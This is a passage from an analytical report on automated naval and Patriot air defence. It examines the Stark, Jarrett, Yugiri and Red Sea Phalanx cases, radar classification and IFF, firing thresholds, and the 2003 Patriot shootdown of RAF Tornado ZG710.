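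The simulation's figures also imply that Phalanx matters most against fast missiles that leave no time for a second round of interceptors. Each interceptor has an assumed 70 percent chance of hitting, and Phalanx has an assumed 50 percent chance. If these chances are independent, a missile gets past two interceptors 9 percent of the time, and Phalanx reduces this to 4.5 percent. If the ship has time to fire two more interceptors, the missile gets past all four less than 1 percent of the time, so Phalanx adds little. Real failures are often related, however. A crew that doesn't know it is under attack, for example, may use none of its weapons.

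### USS Stark, 1987

The frigate USS Stark had Phalanx but not Aegis when Iraq attacked it. Crane (2019), in *Remembering the attack on the USS Stark*, reports 37 dead and 21 wounded. Two accounts of the Phalanx gun's setting differ, but in neither was it set to fire by itself. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* puts the order to place Phalanx on standby at about 21:08, a minute before the lookout's warning. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning*, the captain, Glenn Brindel, instead said that he was keeping the gun in manual mode and had no time to switch it to automatic.

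The Times' unnamed sources said that the gun was not in full working order, although they knew of no evidence that it could not have fired in automatic. One official was troubled that it had apparently given no alarm, which it should have done even in manual. The ship's heading may also have mattered. In *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers*, the newspaper reported that the crew had not turned the ship to bring the gun to bear on the attack. The superstructure of a frigate like the Stark blocks part of the gun's field of fire in every mode.

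Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, who led the Navy's investigation, concluded that the Stark's combat system could have defended the ship without it taking the first hit "if properly employed", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*. His conclusion supports automatic fire only in part. The crew ran out of time at the end, and a gun already in automatic might have stopped a missile that the officer in charge did not know was coming. But a surveillance plane had alerted the Stark to the Iraqi aircraft more than an hour before the attack, and the ship was tracking it from 70 nautical miles away, according to a Los Angeles Times (1987) summary of an official report. The crew had time to turn the ship and prepare the gun, but they thought the aircraft was friendly.

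The captain's choice about when to enable Phalanx mattered more than the gun's speed. Galluch told Scharre that commanding officers are always weighing readiness to fire against the risk of firing by accident. On an ordinary patrol near friendly ships and aircraft, a captain has reason to leave Phalanx off, which is a bad choice only if someone attacks.

Later ships without Aegis received another form of automation. A Navy training text, *Ship Self-Defense System (SSDS)*, describes a network that connects a ship's existing sensors and weapons and automates the sequence from detection to engagement. The network does not improve any individual sensor or weapon, so it would not have given the Stark's gun a clear line of fire.

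### USS Jarrett and the Yugiri

Accidents involving Phalanx show why captains hesitate to use its automatic mode. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraq fired an anti-ship missile at a group of ships that included the battleship USS Missouri and the frigate USS Jarrett. The Missouri launched chaff, clouds of metal-coated strips that reflect radar and draw missiles away. The Jarrett's Phalanx, which was in automatic mode, fired at the chaff. Four rounds hit the Missouri, a few miles away, but killed no one. The British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot down the missile.

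The gun's radar had found something real, but the computer had classified it wrongly. The Jarrett's crew could have prevented the burst by leaving the gun off, but they were under attack and had good reason to enable it. A rule against firing in the Missouri's direction would have been more useful, although it would have left that side of the Jarrett unprotected. The accident also showed that a close-range gun can do damage well beyond the distance at which it can reliably hit a missile, because rounds that miss keep going.

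In June 1996, the Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down a US Navy A-6 attack aircraft with its Phalanx gun during an exercise in the Pacific. The aircraft was towing a target for the gun. Both crew members ejected and survived. Investigators concluded that the ship's gunnery officer had given the order to fire too early, while the A-6 was still within the gun's range.

In this case a person gave the order to fire, but he was approving a shot at the towed target, and the gun selected its own target once it was free to fire. An order to fire provides little protection unless it also restricts the weapon to a particular track. In both accidents there was enough time to identify the aircraft or ship. The Yugiri's crew knew throughout the exercise that the A-6 was there.

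### The Red Sea and the Gulf, 2023 to 2026

From late 2023, US destroyers in the Red Sea shot down missiles and drones that Houthi forces launched from Yemen. The closest publicly confirmed approach of the early months came on 30 January 2024, when an anti-ship cruise missile got within a nautical mile of the destroyer USS Gravely. A defence official confirmed to Military Times that Phalanx had destroyed it (*A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely*, 2024). Earlier interceptions had been at eight miles or more, and this was the gun's first use against the Houthi missiles, according to a CNN report carried by KTVZ as *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea*. The Navy had by then fought more than 40 engagements off Yemen since October, according to *Danger for Sailors Grows as Houthi Missile Gets Within 1 Mile* (2024).

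The Gravely is an Aegis destroyer with weapons that reach much farther than Phalanx. The official declined to explain why the ship had needed the gun but rejected the idea that Houthi attacks had become more sophisticated. TWZ's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer* called it unclear how the missile got through. The crew may have detected it late, in which case automatic fire by Phalanx made up for a failure of warning. Or interceptors may have missed it, in which case the gun was one more layer in a defence already under way.

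The public accounts of the interception do not establish who or what gave the final command either. If the missile flew at 300 m/s, it took about 40 seconds to get from eight miles away to one, and the crew could have enabled the gun during that time or hours earlier. At that speed, the missile was about 6 seconds from the ship at one nautical mile, so Phalanx very likely started firing automatically, but that is an inference from the numbers.

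There is less evidence for Aegis. The captain of the destroyer USS Carney reported having nine to 20 seconds against Houthi ballistic missiles. A fully manual shot at the speed Scharre saw might take longer than that, although a crew on alert, with part of the work already automated, could perhaps manage it. The captain also described checks that people had to make before a launch, which fits a semi-automatic setting better than Auto-Special. Neither point is conclusive, because a ship can use different settings for ballistic missiles, cruise missiles and drones on the same day.

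The Navy appears to have published nothing that settles the matter for the Red Sea or for the fighting in the Gulf up to 2026. Outsiders know many of the weapons that ships fired and some of the targets, but not which doctrine statements were active, how often Auto-Special launched a missile, or how often a sailor stopped it. The dozens of successful interceptions are therefore evidence that US crews and their systems could respond in time, but they don't show whether the ships needed automatic fire to do so.

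## How a computer decides that an object is a threat

Before a computer can engage a track automatically, the track must be classified by the kind of object it is and identified as friendly or hostile. *Patriot Air Defense System*, a chapter of a U.S. Army field manual, lists classification and identification as separate functions of the radar, and either can go wrong without the other. A computer may correctly classify a track as a fighter but mistake an ally's fighter for an enemy's. Misclassifying a track is more dangerous, because an incoming missile can hardly be friendly, so once the computer has classified an aircraft as a ballistic missile, nobody is likely to ask whose aircraft it is.

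### Classifying an object by how it moves

An ordinary radar cannot make out an object's shape. The US Office of Technology Assessment's *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* (1993) explains that a typical radar pulse lasts about a millionth of a second, during which radio waves travel about 300 metres. The radar has trouble resolving details much smaller than that, so a fighter and a missile both show up as blobs.

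The computer relies mainly on the object's movement. According to MIT Technology Review, Patriot's computers use altitude, speed and trajectory. The Cove, an Australian Army professional education website, also lists range and angle of descent. The exact limits for these measurements are not public.

A ballistic missile near the end of its flight is the easiest object to classify, because no ordinary aircraft falls so steeply or so fast. An anti-radiation missile is harder to classify because it is usually launched from an aircraft, so it starts at an aircraft's altitude before descending toward the radar it is homing on. Designs also differ greatly in speed, and the slower ones fly at speeds that fast jets can reach.

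An aircraft returning to base can fit the same description. Patriot batteries often defend air bases, so the pilot flies roughly toward the battery, fast and losing height. For a while the aircraft's speed, altitude, heading and angle of descent may all match those of a missile. Their paths separate when the pilot levels off or turns toward the runway, while a missile would keep flying toward the radar.

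Waiting for that moment uses up some of the time available, and how much this matters depends on the object's speed. A missile at 900 m/s covers 30 km in about 33 seconds, which leaves little time to watch it, but its speed alone should distinguish it from an aircraft descending to land. A missile at 300 m/s takes 100 seconds to cover the same distance. Slow tracks look the most like a returning jet, and they also leave the most time for a second look.

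Radar can sometimes identify a jet's engine as well as measure its movement. The engine's spinning fan blades slightly shift the frequency of the echo, in a pattern that depends on the type of engine. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, this should at least distinguish a fighter from a transport aircraft. The technique identifies the engine rather than the aircraft, though, and works only from certain angles. A rocket motor has no fan, so the same effect could in principle help to tell a jet from a rocket-powered missile. In 1993 Patriot batteries could not establish on their own that an aircraft was hostile and depended on higher headquarters for that.

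All of these methods assume that the track corresponds to a real object. A false track can still have the speed and descent of a threat, as did the ballistic missile track that led to the loss of the F/A-18.

### What an IFF reply proves

IFF gets round the problem of shape by asking the aircraft directly. The US version, called Mark XII, asks on one radio frequency and listens for the reply on another. Three of its modes matter here:

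- Mode 1 is unencrypted, so an enemy who learns the code can copy the reply.
- Mode 4 encrypts the exchange, so only a transponder with the right key can answer correctly. That is why a valid Mode 4 reply cancels a Patriot engagement, while a Mode 1 reply only puts it on hold.
- Mode 5 is the encrypted mode that has since replaced Mode 4 in US and NATO forces. It has stronger encryption and can send the aircraft's position with the reply.

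Mode 5 came too late for the Iraq war. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, investigated Patriot's performance in the war and heard a briefing on Mode 5's development in February 2004.

In every mode, IFF can confirm that an aircraft is friendly but not that it is hostile. An aircraft that is not hostile may fail to respond because its transponder is broken, because someone loaded the wrong code or none, or because it belongs to a neutral country and carries no military equipment. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that where most aircraft are friendly, a failure to respond "will probably not be justification to fire".

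An aircraft's failure to reply to an identification request is weak evidence that it is hostile. Ralston (1999), in *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration*, worked out for the US military how to combine several uncertain sources into one identification. In his example, which uses invented figures, 40 percent of friendly aircraft and 90 percent of hostile ones fail to reply. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 aircraft are friendly. Then 360 friendly aircraft and 90 hostile ones are silent, so a silent aircraft has a 20 percent chance of being hostile. If 990 of the 1,000 are friendly, the chance falls to about 2 percent, although the equipment works as before.

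A better transponder would make a missing reply more informative, but US forces went into Iraq knowing that Mode 4 was unreliable. Three months before the invasion, the ALSA Center's *MTTP for Combat Identification in a Joint Integrated Air Defense System (IFF)* (2002), a guide for all the US services, still called Mode 4 the primary means of identifying friendly forces. It also told commanders to prepare for Mode 4 not working normally, for example by changing the rules of engagement or relying more on data links. The Defense Science Board later found that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly" in the war. The Board said the same weakness had appeared in many training exercises, and that it could not understand why nobody had fixed it.

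A failed transponder can also distort how the computer classifies an aircraft. The Ministry of Defence explains that Patriot recognised hostile missiles partly by their flight path and partly by other features, including the lack of an IFF reply. This is reasonable, since missiles carry no transponders, but the same silence then counts both for "missile" and against "friend", and an operator reading the display may take these for two separate pieces of evidence. In Ralston's example, silence multiplies the odds that a track is hostile rather than friendly by 2.25. Counting it twice multiplies them by about 5 and raises the 20 percent chance to 36 percent.

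### How sure the crew or the computer has to be

A rule that makes shooting at a friend less likely usually makes letting an enemy through more likely, and vice versa. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Avoiding Fratricide* (1993), an earlier chapter of the same study, notes that rules of engagement reflect how much harm each mistake would do compared with the other. They may require a soldier to assume that an ambiguous target is friendly until proven hostile, or hostile until proven friendly.

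The comparison can be written as a formula. Let *p* be the probability that the track is hostile, L_false the loss from shooting at a friend, and L_miss the loss from letting a real threat through. Firing has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × L_false. Holding fire has an expected loss of *p* × L_miss. Firing is therefore the better choice when

*p* > L_false / (L_false + L_miss)

If the interceptor is as likely to hit a friendly aircraft as a real missile, its accuracy cancels from both sides. Ralston's method gives the same rule when the only possible labels are "friend" and "hostile".

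Bertuccelli's study of Patriot estimates that a missile that gets through could kill thousands of people, while a wrong shot at a military aircraft would kill fewer than ten. The table uses 1,000 deaths for a chemical warhead and 10 for a wrong shot. For comparison, it includes a conventional warhead as deadly as the Scud that killed 28 people at Dhahran. For an anti-radiation missile, the figure is 3, on the assumption that the missile kills all the soldiers in the control station near the uncrewed radar.

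| Threat | Deaths if it gets through | Fire if the chance that it is real exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missile with a chemical warhead | 1,000 | 1% |
| Ballistic missile with a conventional warhead | 28 | 26% |
| Anti-radiation missile, counting the crew only | 3 | 77% |
| Anti-radiation missile, counting lost protection too | 13 | 43% |

The last row includes the people the battery can no longer defend if it loses its radar. It assumes a 1 in 100 chance that a chemical missile then gets through and kills 1,000 people, which adds 10 expected deaths. Someone who thought such an attack was imminent would use a higher probability and get a lower threshold.

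These thresholds are rough, but the first row is far enough from the others that the gap would remain even if the inputs changed considerably. A crew defending a city against chemical weapons should fire even at a track that is very probably not a threat, while a crew defending its own radar should require much better evidence. Commanders may also count a fratricide as worse than an equal number of deaths from enemy fire because it damages trust between allies and makes soldiers overcautious, effects the Office of Technology Assessment describes. If a wrong shot counts five times as heavily, the threshold for the chemical missile rises only to about 5 percent, but the threshold for the anti-radiation missile, counting the crew only, rises to 94 percent.

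The formula also assumes that the crew must fire immediately or not at all. If they can wait another ten seconds and still shoot, holding fire adds very little risk. The threshold applies in full only at the last moment when a launch would still be useful.

Bertuccelli doubted that Patriot crews behaved as such a formula recommends. They apparently kept the same threshold and the same trust in the system even though it was known to produce false targets. He suggested that a realistic model would have to include time pressure and perhaps crews' mistaken beliefs about the system's reliability.

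### Nine missiles among 41,000 sorties

The probability *p* depends on how the track looks and how common real threats are. In Iraq, real threats were very rare. The Defense Science Board counted nine ballistic missiles that threatened areas Patriot was defending, compared with about 41,000 coalition sorties (flights by single aircraft) in 30 days. It put the ratio at roughly 4,000 to 1.

Patriot's two wrong shots amount to one in 20,500 sorties, so by that measure the system was right more than 99.99 percent of the time. But US Patriot units made only 11 engagements, so the two errors were 18 percent of the total, a rate that Hawley reports the Army found unacceptable. Errors were rare per sortie but made up a large share of the shots because there were so many friendly aircraft and so few enemy missiles.

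Suppose the Army had wanted no more than 1 percent of engagements to be wrong shots. With nine correct shots, the maximum number of wrong ones, *w*, is given by *w* / (9 + *w*) = 0.01, so *w* = 1/11. That is one wrong shot in eleven wars of the same size, or about one in 450,000 sorties. The system would have had to make wrong shots about 22 times less often than it did.

The 18 percent also depends on how many missiles Iraq fired. If Iraq had fired 198 and Patriot had engaged them all, the same two mistakes, which destroyed an F/A-18 and a Tornado, would have been 1 percent of 200 engagements. The percentage is therefore a fair measure of how much to trust a particular engagement, but a poor way to compare wars in which different numbers of missiles were fired.

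The figures need several qualifications:

- A sortie is not a radar observation. Some aircraft never came near a Patriot battery and others flew past several. The coalition had about 60 batteries, and the Defense Science Board thought that possible observations of friendly aircraft ran into the millions. Two errors in 2.46 million (41,000 sorties times 60 batteries) would be one in 1.2 million. The required 22-fold improvement stays the same whichever way one counts.
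- Two events are too few to fix a rate. If wrong shots occur at random, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between one in 5,700 sorties and one in 170,000, and the share of wrong engagements between 2 and 52 percent.
- The F/A-18 was hit after Patriot reported a missile that did not exist. The number of such false tracks may depend more on how many radars are operating close together than on how many aircraft are flying.
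- Nine missiles in 30 days is an average. In the minutes after a warning of an Iraqi launch, a real missile was far more likely than the average implies, and in the hours between launches it was less likely.

The average also hides a difference between ballistic and anti-radiation missiles. Patriot units fired at ten supposed ballistic missiles, nine of which were real, and at one supposed anti-radiation missile, which was the Tornado. One case is too few to establish a rate, but it fits the calculations. Ballistic missiles have both the lower threshold and the more distinctive flight path. At the war's average ratio of friendly sorties to missiles, the evidence for a chemical missile has to be only about 46 times likelier to come from a missile than from a friendly aircraft. The missile's path should easily provide that evidence if the track is real. If anti-radiation missiles had been equally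 common, the evidence for one would have had to be about 3,500 times likelier, or 15,000 times if only the crew's lives count. A fast descent toward the radar with no IFF reply is much weaker evidence than that.

### Broad and narrow criteria

Classification criteria broad enough to catch unfamiliar threats also match some friendly aircraft. Narrowing the criteria spares those aircraft but may let through a missile that behaves unexpectedly. Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles had to cover designs from all over the world, and they were broad enough to include the Tornado.

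Ralston gives a numerical example of this choice using four sources of information: IFF, visual observation, a data link to other units, and a radar technique for recognising aircraft types. Each source can give two or three results, so there are 54 possible combinations. Ralston ranks these by their likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier a hostile aircraft is to produce a combination than a friendly one. The strictest sensible rule allows firing only on the top-ranked combination, and looser rules add the next combinations in order. He uses five labels instead of two, with "unknown, assume enemy" just below "hostile", and normally only "hostile" leads to an engagement.

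The table applies his made-up figures to 900 friendly aircraft and 100 hostile ones. Under the loose rule, the defenders also fire at everything labelled "unknown, assume enemy".

| Rule | Hostile aircraft shot at, of 100 | Friendly aircraft shot at, of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| Four sources, strict | 13 | about 0.5 |
| Four sources, moderate | 50 | about 9 |
| Four sources, loose | 78 | 40 |
| Seven sources, moderate | 50 | about 2 |

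With four sources, the defenders can only trade one kind of error for the other. Adding three more, such as whether the aircraft is following the agreed flight routes, reduces friendly losses without letting more enemies through. None of the added sources is very accurate, but they help because Ralston assumes that their errors are unrelated. That assumption may be too generous, since an aircraft with a complete power failure could stop answering IFF, drop off the data link and stray from its route all at once.

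Ralston's strict rule lets 87 of 100 hostile aircraft past, but under the penalties he assumes for each kind of error, it is the best rule when nine out of ten aircraft are friendly, because firing then requires a likelihood ratio of 81. When 99 out of 100 are friendly, firing requires a ratio of 891. His four sources together can produce a ratio of at most 270, when there is no IFF reply and each of the others gives a hostile reading, so the best rule is never to fire. He says this situation could arise after several days of successful air combat, and the coalition, with 41,000 sorties over Iraq, was well past that point. He assumes that hitting a friend is worse than missing an enemy, so the answer would change if letting one hostile aircraft past could kill a thousand people.

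Patriot followed something close to the never-fire rule against aircraft in the 1991 Gulf War. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, its batteries stayed on weapons hold for aircraft throughout. Friendly pilots often strayed into areas that the Army's air defences were guarding, but no ground unit shot one down. Patriot contributed almost nothing to defence against aircraft, but this mattered little because the coalition controlled the sky. A strict rule may do more harm in a more even fight. Some people alleged after the war that strict identification requirements had spared an Iraqi fighter that went on to shoot down a US jet, although the Pentagon believed at the time that a surface-to-air missile was responsible.

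A defender can also leave uncertain tracks unlabelled. Ralston calculates that if no more than 1 percent of friends may be called hostile and no more than 1 percent of enemies friendly, his four sources leave a large share of tracks without a label. That is sensible for an aircraft at medium altitude, because the crew can use the remaining minutes to find out more. It is of little use against a missile that arrives in 20 seconds, because leaving the track unlabelled then amounts to deciding not to fire.

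### Brittleness

Hawley, who called Patriot's rules brittle, attributes the problem to computer-based rules operating in "a black-and-white world". A brittle rule gives an unusual case the same definite label as a typical one, while a person who is unsure may hesitate or ask someone.

A hypothetical rule classifies a track as an anti-radiation missile if it is descending, moves faster than 200 m/s, points within five degrees of the radar and does not reply to IFF. The IFF condition excludes friendly aircraft as long as they reply. If the transponder fails on a friendly aircraft that meets the other three conditions, the rule classifies it as a missile, and the screen shows the same symbol as it would for a real one.

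Someone with more context might know that the "missile" had followed the normal return route for the past ten minutes, that another aircraft had just landed ahead of it, or that no enemy aircraft had taken off that day. The rule cannot use these facts because nobody wrote conditions for them. The system is most likely to be wrong when such facts matter most.

According to Hawley, several operational tests before 2003 had shown the Army that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. Software upgrades did not fully correct the problem, and the test results did not change how the Army trained its crews. He writes that the people responsible assumed operators would make up for the errors, but that nobody tested whether they could.

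Designers can make a rule less brittle by adding conditions, such as an exemption for aircraft in the return corridor, but each condition brings its own exceptions. An enemy can watch where friendly aircraft fly and send its own aircraft along the same corridor, so the Office of Technology Assessment advises moving corridors frequently. Every battery then needs the new corridor in its computer before the next aircraft uses it, and a battery with a poor radio link may still be using the old one.

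## The Tornado shot down on 23 March 2003

Tornado ZG710 was the second of a pair of RAF aircraft flying back from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. A Patriot missile destroyed it at 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003. British documents date the loss to 22 March because it happened at 23:48 UTC.

The fullest public account is the Ministry of Defence's summary of an RAF Board of Inquiry. The Board had the wreckage, the aircraft's data recorder and statements from British and American witnesses, and it shared information with a parallel US Army investigation. In 2007 Hawley, whose team read documents from the American inquiries, described the inquiries' reports as classified.

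### The descent and the shot

Ground crew tested the Tornado's IFF before the engines started and found it working. On the way back into Kuwait, the crew ran through their checks and noted that the IFF switches were in the right position. The pilot, Kevin Main, then began his descent towards the base, from 23,000 feet according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004).

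As the aircraft began to descend, its path met the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. A Patriot crew who had been watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The system sent an IFF query and received no reply. The crew fired a single missile, which hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet. Main and his navigator, David Williams, died instantly, before either had started to eject.

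Scharre's *Army of None* describes the same night from inside the control station. The crew had trained on newer equipment than they were using, and the Army had attached them to a battalion they had never worked with. The night before, they had shot down a ballistic missile, their first of the war, so they had just seen the system work against a real threat. A little over an hour before the Tornado appeared, a US soldier threw a grenade into a command tent at a nearby base. Soldiers from the battery went out to guard its perimeter, leaving only the usual crew of three in the station, a lieutenant in charge and two enlisted soldiers, with nobody extra to help them make decisions.

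The lieutenant asked the other Patriot units by radio whether they could see an anti-radiation missile. None could, though their radars may not have been positioned to see one. She had no report of friendly aircraft in the area and decided to fire. When the track vanished, the crew believed they had destroyed a missile. The first sign of the mistake came after the other Tornado landed and ZG710 did not.

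### Who fired

The Ministry of Defence states that "the Patriot crew launched the missile". According to both Scharre's account and the American finding, people made the decision. The computer classified the aircraft, and the crew accepted the classification.

None of these accounts gives the battery's engagement mode. They describe a lieutenant who consulted her neighbours and then decided, which suggests semi-automatic mode, but some evidence points the other way. Scharre reports that after the shootdown the Army ordered units to use manual mode, his name for semi-automatic, against anti-radiation missiles. That order would have had little point if every battery was already doing so. In automatic mode, the lieutenant could still have fired by hand or let the countdown run out, which an investigator might also describe as the crew launching.

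Two later descriptions do not establish that the battery was set to engage automatically. Flight International (2004) reported that the system was in "autonomous mode", which here means that the battery was working without its communications equipment. A battery cut off in that way can still require an order for every shot. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites an Army manual under which crews typically engage anti-radiation missiles automatically, but the manual appeared many years after the war and doesn't show how this battery was set up.

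Brookings also argues that the automation and its speed were probably enough on their own to cause the shootdown. This is hard to reconcile with the British findings. The computer misclassified the aircraft, but a working transponder would have corrected the error, and the crew had some time to question the classification. If the battery was in semi-automatic mode, a person had to give the order to fire, and that requirement did not prevent the shootdown.

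### The transponder

The Board named eight contributory factors and did not rank them. Some of them would have made much more difference than others.

The Board was most confident about the transponder, concluding that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the engagement. With working IFF, the Tornado would almost certainly have landed. An RAF Regiment missile unit regularly checked the IFF of departing aircraft and had logged no fault with the Tornado's. However, the Board found no firm evidence that ZG710 had answered a query at any point in its mission.

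The Board thought the most likely explanation was a power supply failure that might not show up in the cockpit. Scharre mentions another possibility, that the crew switched off their IFF over Iraq and forgot to turn it back on. The Board considered this and concluded that the navigator had not disabled the IFF, either by accident or on purpose. The RAF commander who reviewed its findings recommended checking every aircraft's IFF after take-off with a real query and reply, and providing a cockpit warning that covered every type of failure.

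A silent transponder endangers an aircraft only if someone is prepared to fire on a track that does not reply to interrogation. Most of the other factors concern why the Patriot crew was prepared to do so.

### The classification criteria

The Board thought that Patriot's worldwide criteria for anti-radiation missiles "should have been much tauter, based on the known threat from Iraq". According to The Times, Iraq fired no anti-radiation missiles at coalition ground systems during the war, and its air force never fought. SpaceWar's *UK Faults Self And US For Plane Shootdown* reports that the system had no Iraq-specific data indicating that an anti-radiation missile attack was unlikely while no Iraqi aircraft were flying.

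Whether tighter criteria would have excluded the Tornado depends on how its speed and path compared with those of the missiles Iraq was known to have. The Ministry of Defence's summary does not describe the aircraft's speed or path. The Board called the broad criteria a contributory factor but did not say that narrower ones would have prevented the loss.

The Times reported that the aircraft was about 16 miles (26 km) from the battery when the missile hit. Based on the published altitudes, a straight line from there to the radar slopes down at roughly 12 degrees. If the Tornado was flying at 250 m/s and had taken 90 seconds to lose its 5,000 feet, it was descending at about 4 degrees and would have passed some 3.7 km above the battery. The speed and the 90 seconds are assumptions, and some anti-radiation missiles fly a curved path that starts out shallow. Even so, checking whether the track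 pointed at the radar might have shown that this aircraft was not such a missile.

Removing anti-radiation missiles from the criteria altogether would certainly have saved the Tornado. But the war was only days old, and commanders could not yet be sure that Iraq's aircraft would stay on the ground. Narrowing the list to weapons Iraq was thought to own would have been easier to defend.

### The rules of engagement

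The battery's main job was to protect ground troops from missile attack, but its rules also allowed it to fire in self-defence. The Board found these rules "not robust enough" to stop a crew from shooting at a friendly aircraft that the system had classified as an anti-radiation missile. The Cove adds that the battery was on weapons tight and questions whether that was suitable for a crew with so little information about the airspace.

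A rule requiring a second radar to confirm an anti-radiation missile before anyone fired at it could have prevented the shot, though it could not have corrected the classification. No other unit saw such a missile, so the crew would have had to hold fire. If the missile had been real and the neighbouring radars had been facing elsewhere, the battery might have lost its radar under this rule. But a crew protecting only its own battery has less reason to fire on weak evidence.

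### A battery on its own

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could contact the battalion only by radio through a nearby battery, which had voice and data links to headquarters. Scharre attributes the isolation instead to the crew's older equipment, which could not connect with the newer model their battalion used. Both explanations may be true, and in either case the crew could not see what other radars were tracking.

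The Board thought that a better picture would have made the crew more likely to recognise ZG710 as a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working. The Cove explains that the other Tornado's IFF was working and that both aircraft were following the published rules for that airspace. A crew who knew that a pair was returning, and that one had already identified itself, would have had good reason to doubt the symbol on their screen.

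The Board claimed only that this was likely, and the radio calls show why it could not claim more. The lieutenant did radio for help, but she asked whether anyone could see an anti-radiation missile, which assumed that the computer's classification was correct. An operator whose screen showed an unidentified aircraft in the same place could truthfully have answered no. A data link might have shown her that aircraft without her having to ask the right question.

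The battery had no Mode 1 codes, and the Board believed that working without voice and data connections to battalion headquarters might have made them harder to obtain. It judged that the lack of codes made the accident more likely, and SpaceWar reported that the Patriot should have picked up the Tornado's Mode 1 signal. But if a power failure had disabled the transponder, there was no signal to pick up, and loading the codes would not have changed how the system identified ZG710. The codes could then have helped only indirectly, by marking other returning aircraft as friendly.

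Scharre writes that the missing codes would have prevented the Patriot from seeing the Tornado's IFF even if the IFF had been working. But the Board found that the battery's Mode 4 equipment worked throughout the engagement, so the battery would have received a Mode 4 reply if the Tornado had sent one.

### The route home

ZG710 kept to the published speeds and heights for a return to Ali Al Salem. Those procedures did not account for where the Patriot batteries were or which way their missiles could reach. The Board thought the aircraft might otherwise have taken a different route.

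The command structure made this kind of oversight easier. An air operations centre in Saudi Arabia co-ordinated the airspace and had tactical control of all air defence. The land commander, in Kuwait, had operational command of the US Army's ground-based air defence. Liaison staff worked in both headquarters. The Board recommended closer co-ordination between airspace planners and those who ran operations in the airspace.

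A different route could have saved the Tornado by keeping it away from this battery or by changing its angle of approach. Rerouting would not have been dependable protection, however, because batteries defending an air base have to be near where aircraft come in to land.

Procedures also existed for an aircraft whose IFF had failed, but they could not help a crew who did not know about the failure. The last factor on the Board's list was that the instructions on flying without IFF were misleading. It is hard to see how clearer instructions could have changed the outcome, because Main and Williams had no reason to follow them.

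### How long the crew had

The remaining factor is firing doctrine and training, which taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The Board believed that if this crew had delayed, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Whether the crew could safely have delayed depends on how much time they had, and published figures for that differ widely.

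| Account | Time | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Defence | About one minute | Deciding whether to engage |
| The Times | 60 seconds | Deciding whether to engage |
| The Cove | Three minutes | From classification to the destruction of the aircraft |
| Hawley (2007) | Less than 10 seconds | The "engagement decision" timeline |

The Times was reporting on the publication of the Board's findings, so its figure is probably the Ministry's. The one-minute and three-minute figures can both be right, because The Cove also gives the crew about a minute to decide, and its three minutes cover more than the decision. In those three minutes, the system classified the track and queried it, the crew queried it again, the lieutenant spoke to the other units, and the interceptor flew to its target. An interceptor averaging 1,000 m/s, as in the earlier worked example, needs about 26 seconds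 to fly 26 km.

The Board's figure of one minute is better supported than Hawley's ten seconds, which would hardly have been enough for the radio calls. Hawley gives no source, and his figure comes in a sentence about the time available against ballistic missiles, although the crew believed that they were facing an anti-radiation missile. He may have meant only the time between the lieutenant's decision and the launch, or he may have confused the two kinds of engagement. His team had read documents from the inquiries, so his figure may rest on something that is not public.

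The aircraft's loss of height weakly supports the same conclusion. It descended 5,062 feet before the missile hit. If the computer classified it as soon as it started down, a ten-second decision and a 26-second interceptor flight would mean a descent of about 8,400 feet a minute, which is very steep for a return to base. A one-minute decision would mean about 3,500 feet a minute, and the three-minute figure about 1,700. The ten-second figure remains possible if the classification came well after the descent began.

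Having a minute to decide also did not mean that it would have been too late to fire after that minute. The Times described the 16 miles between the aircraft and the battery as one minute's flying time. That implies a speed of about 430 m/s, which is supersonic and unlikely for a Tornado following the published procedures. At 250 m/s, the aircraft would take about 100 seconds to cover the distance. At either speed, the missile hit the aircraft far from the battery.

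According to the formula from the worked example, with the same interceptor and the same 5 km limit, the crew could have launched about 70 seconds later against a target at 430 m/s and about 100 seconds later against one at 250 m/s. A crew might reasonably fire earlier to leave time for a second shot, but even then they could have waited about 55 seconds in the faster case and 90 in the slower. These numbers depend on a newspaper's estimate of the distance and on an illustrative interceptor, but the margin is large enough that the crew could still have waited if both were considerably off.

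So the crew probably could have waited, and the Board thought that waiting would probably have been enough, but they had no particular reason to wait. Their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats and had not prepared them for the threats specific to Iraq or for false alarms. The Board described the crew as fully trained, while Flight International calls the operators newly trained and The Times calls the crew inexperienced. All three descriptions can be true of soldiers who have just passed the Army's course.

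### The American finding

US Central Command announced the result of its own investigation on 14 May 2004, the day the British summary came out. According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), the investigation found that a failure in the Tornado's transponder had led the Patriot system to misidentify the aircraft. It also found that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. Investigators found no negligence, and nobody faced charges or discipline.

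The two countries agreed on the facts but emphasised different causes. The only technical cause in Central Command's announcement was a fault in the British aircraft. Five of the Board's eight factors concerned Patriot, its rules or how the battery was operating. In a statement to Parliament the same day, the defence minister Caplin (2004) named the transponder first, then the wide classification criteria and the weak rules of engagement.

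Central Command and the Board also agreed that the crew had followed the rules. Central Command gave this as part of its explanation for why nobody was at fault, whereas the Board took it as a reason to criticise the rules.

*Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), an American military information paper from the September before the announcement, warned that problems with training and with connecting different systems may have contributed to friendly fire. In its classified report, the US Army's board of inquiry also criticised the training of Patriot crews.

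The Army kept the lieutenant at her post while it investigated. The next night her battery shot down another ballistic missile, and it shot down two more before the end of the war. By Scharre's count, her battery made four of the nine successful interceptions.

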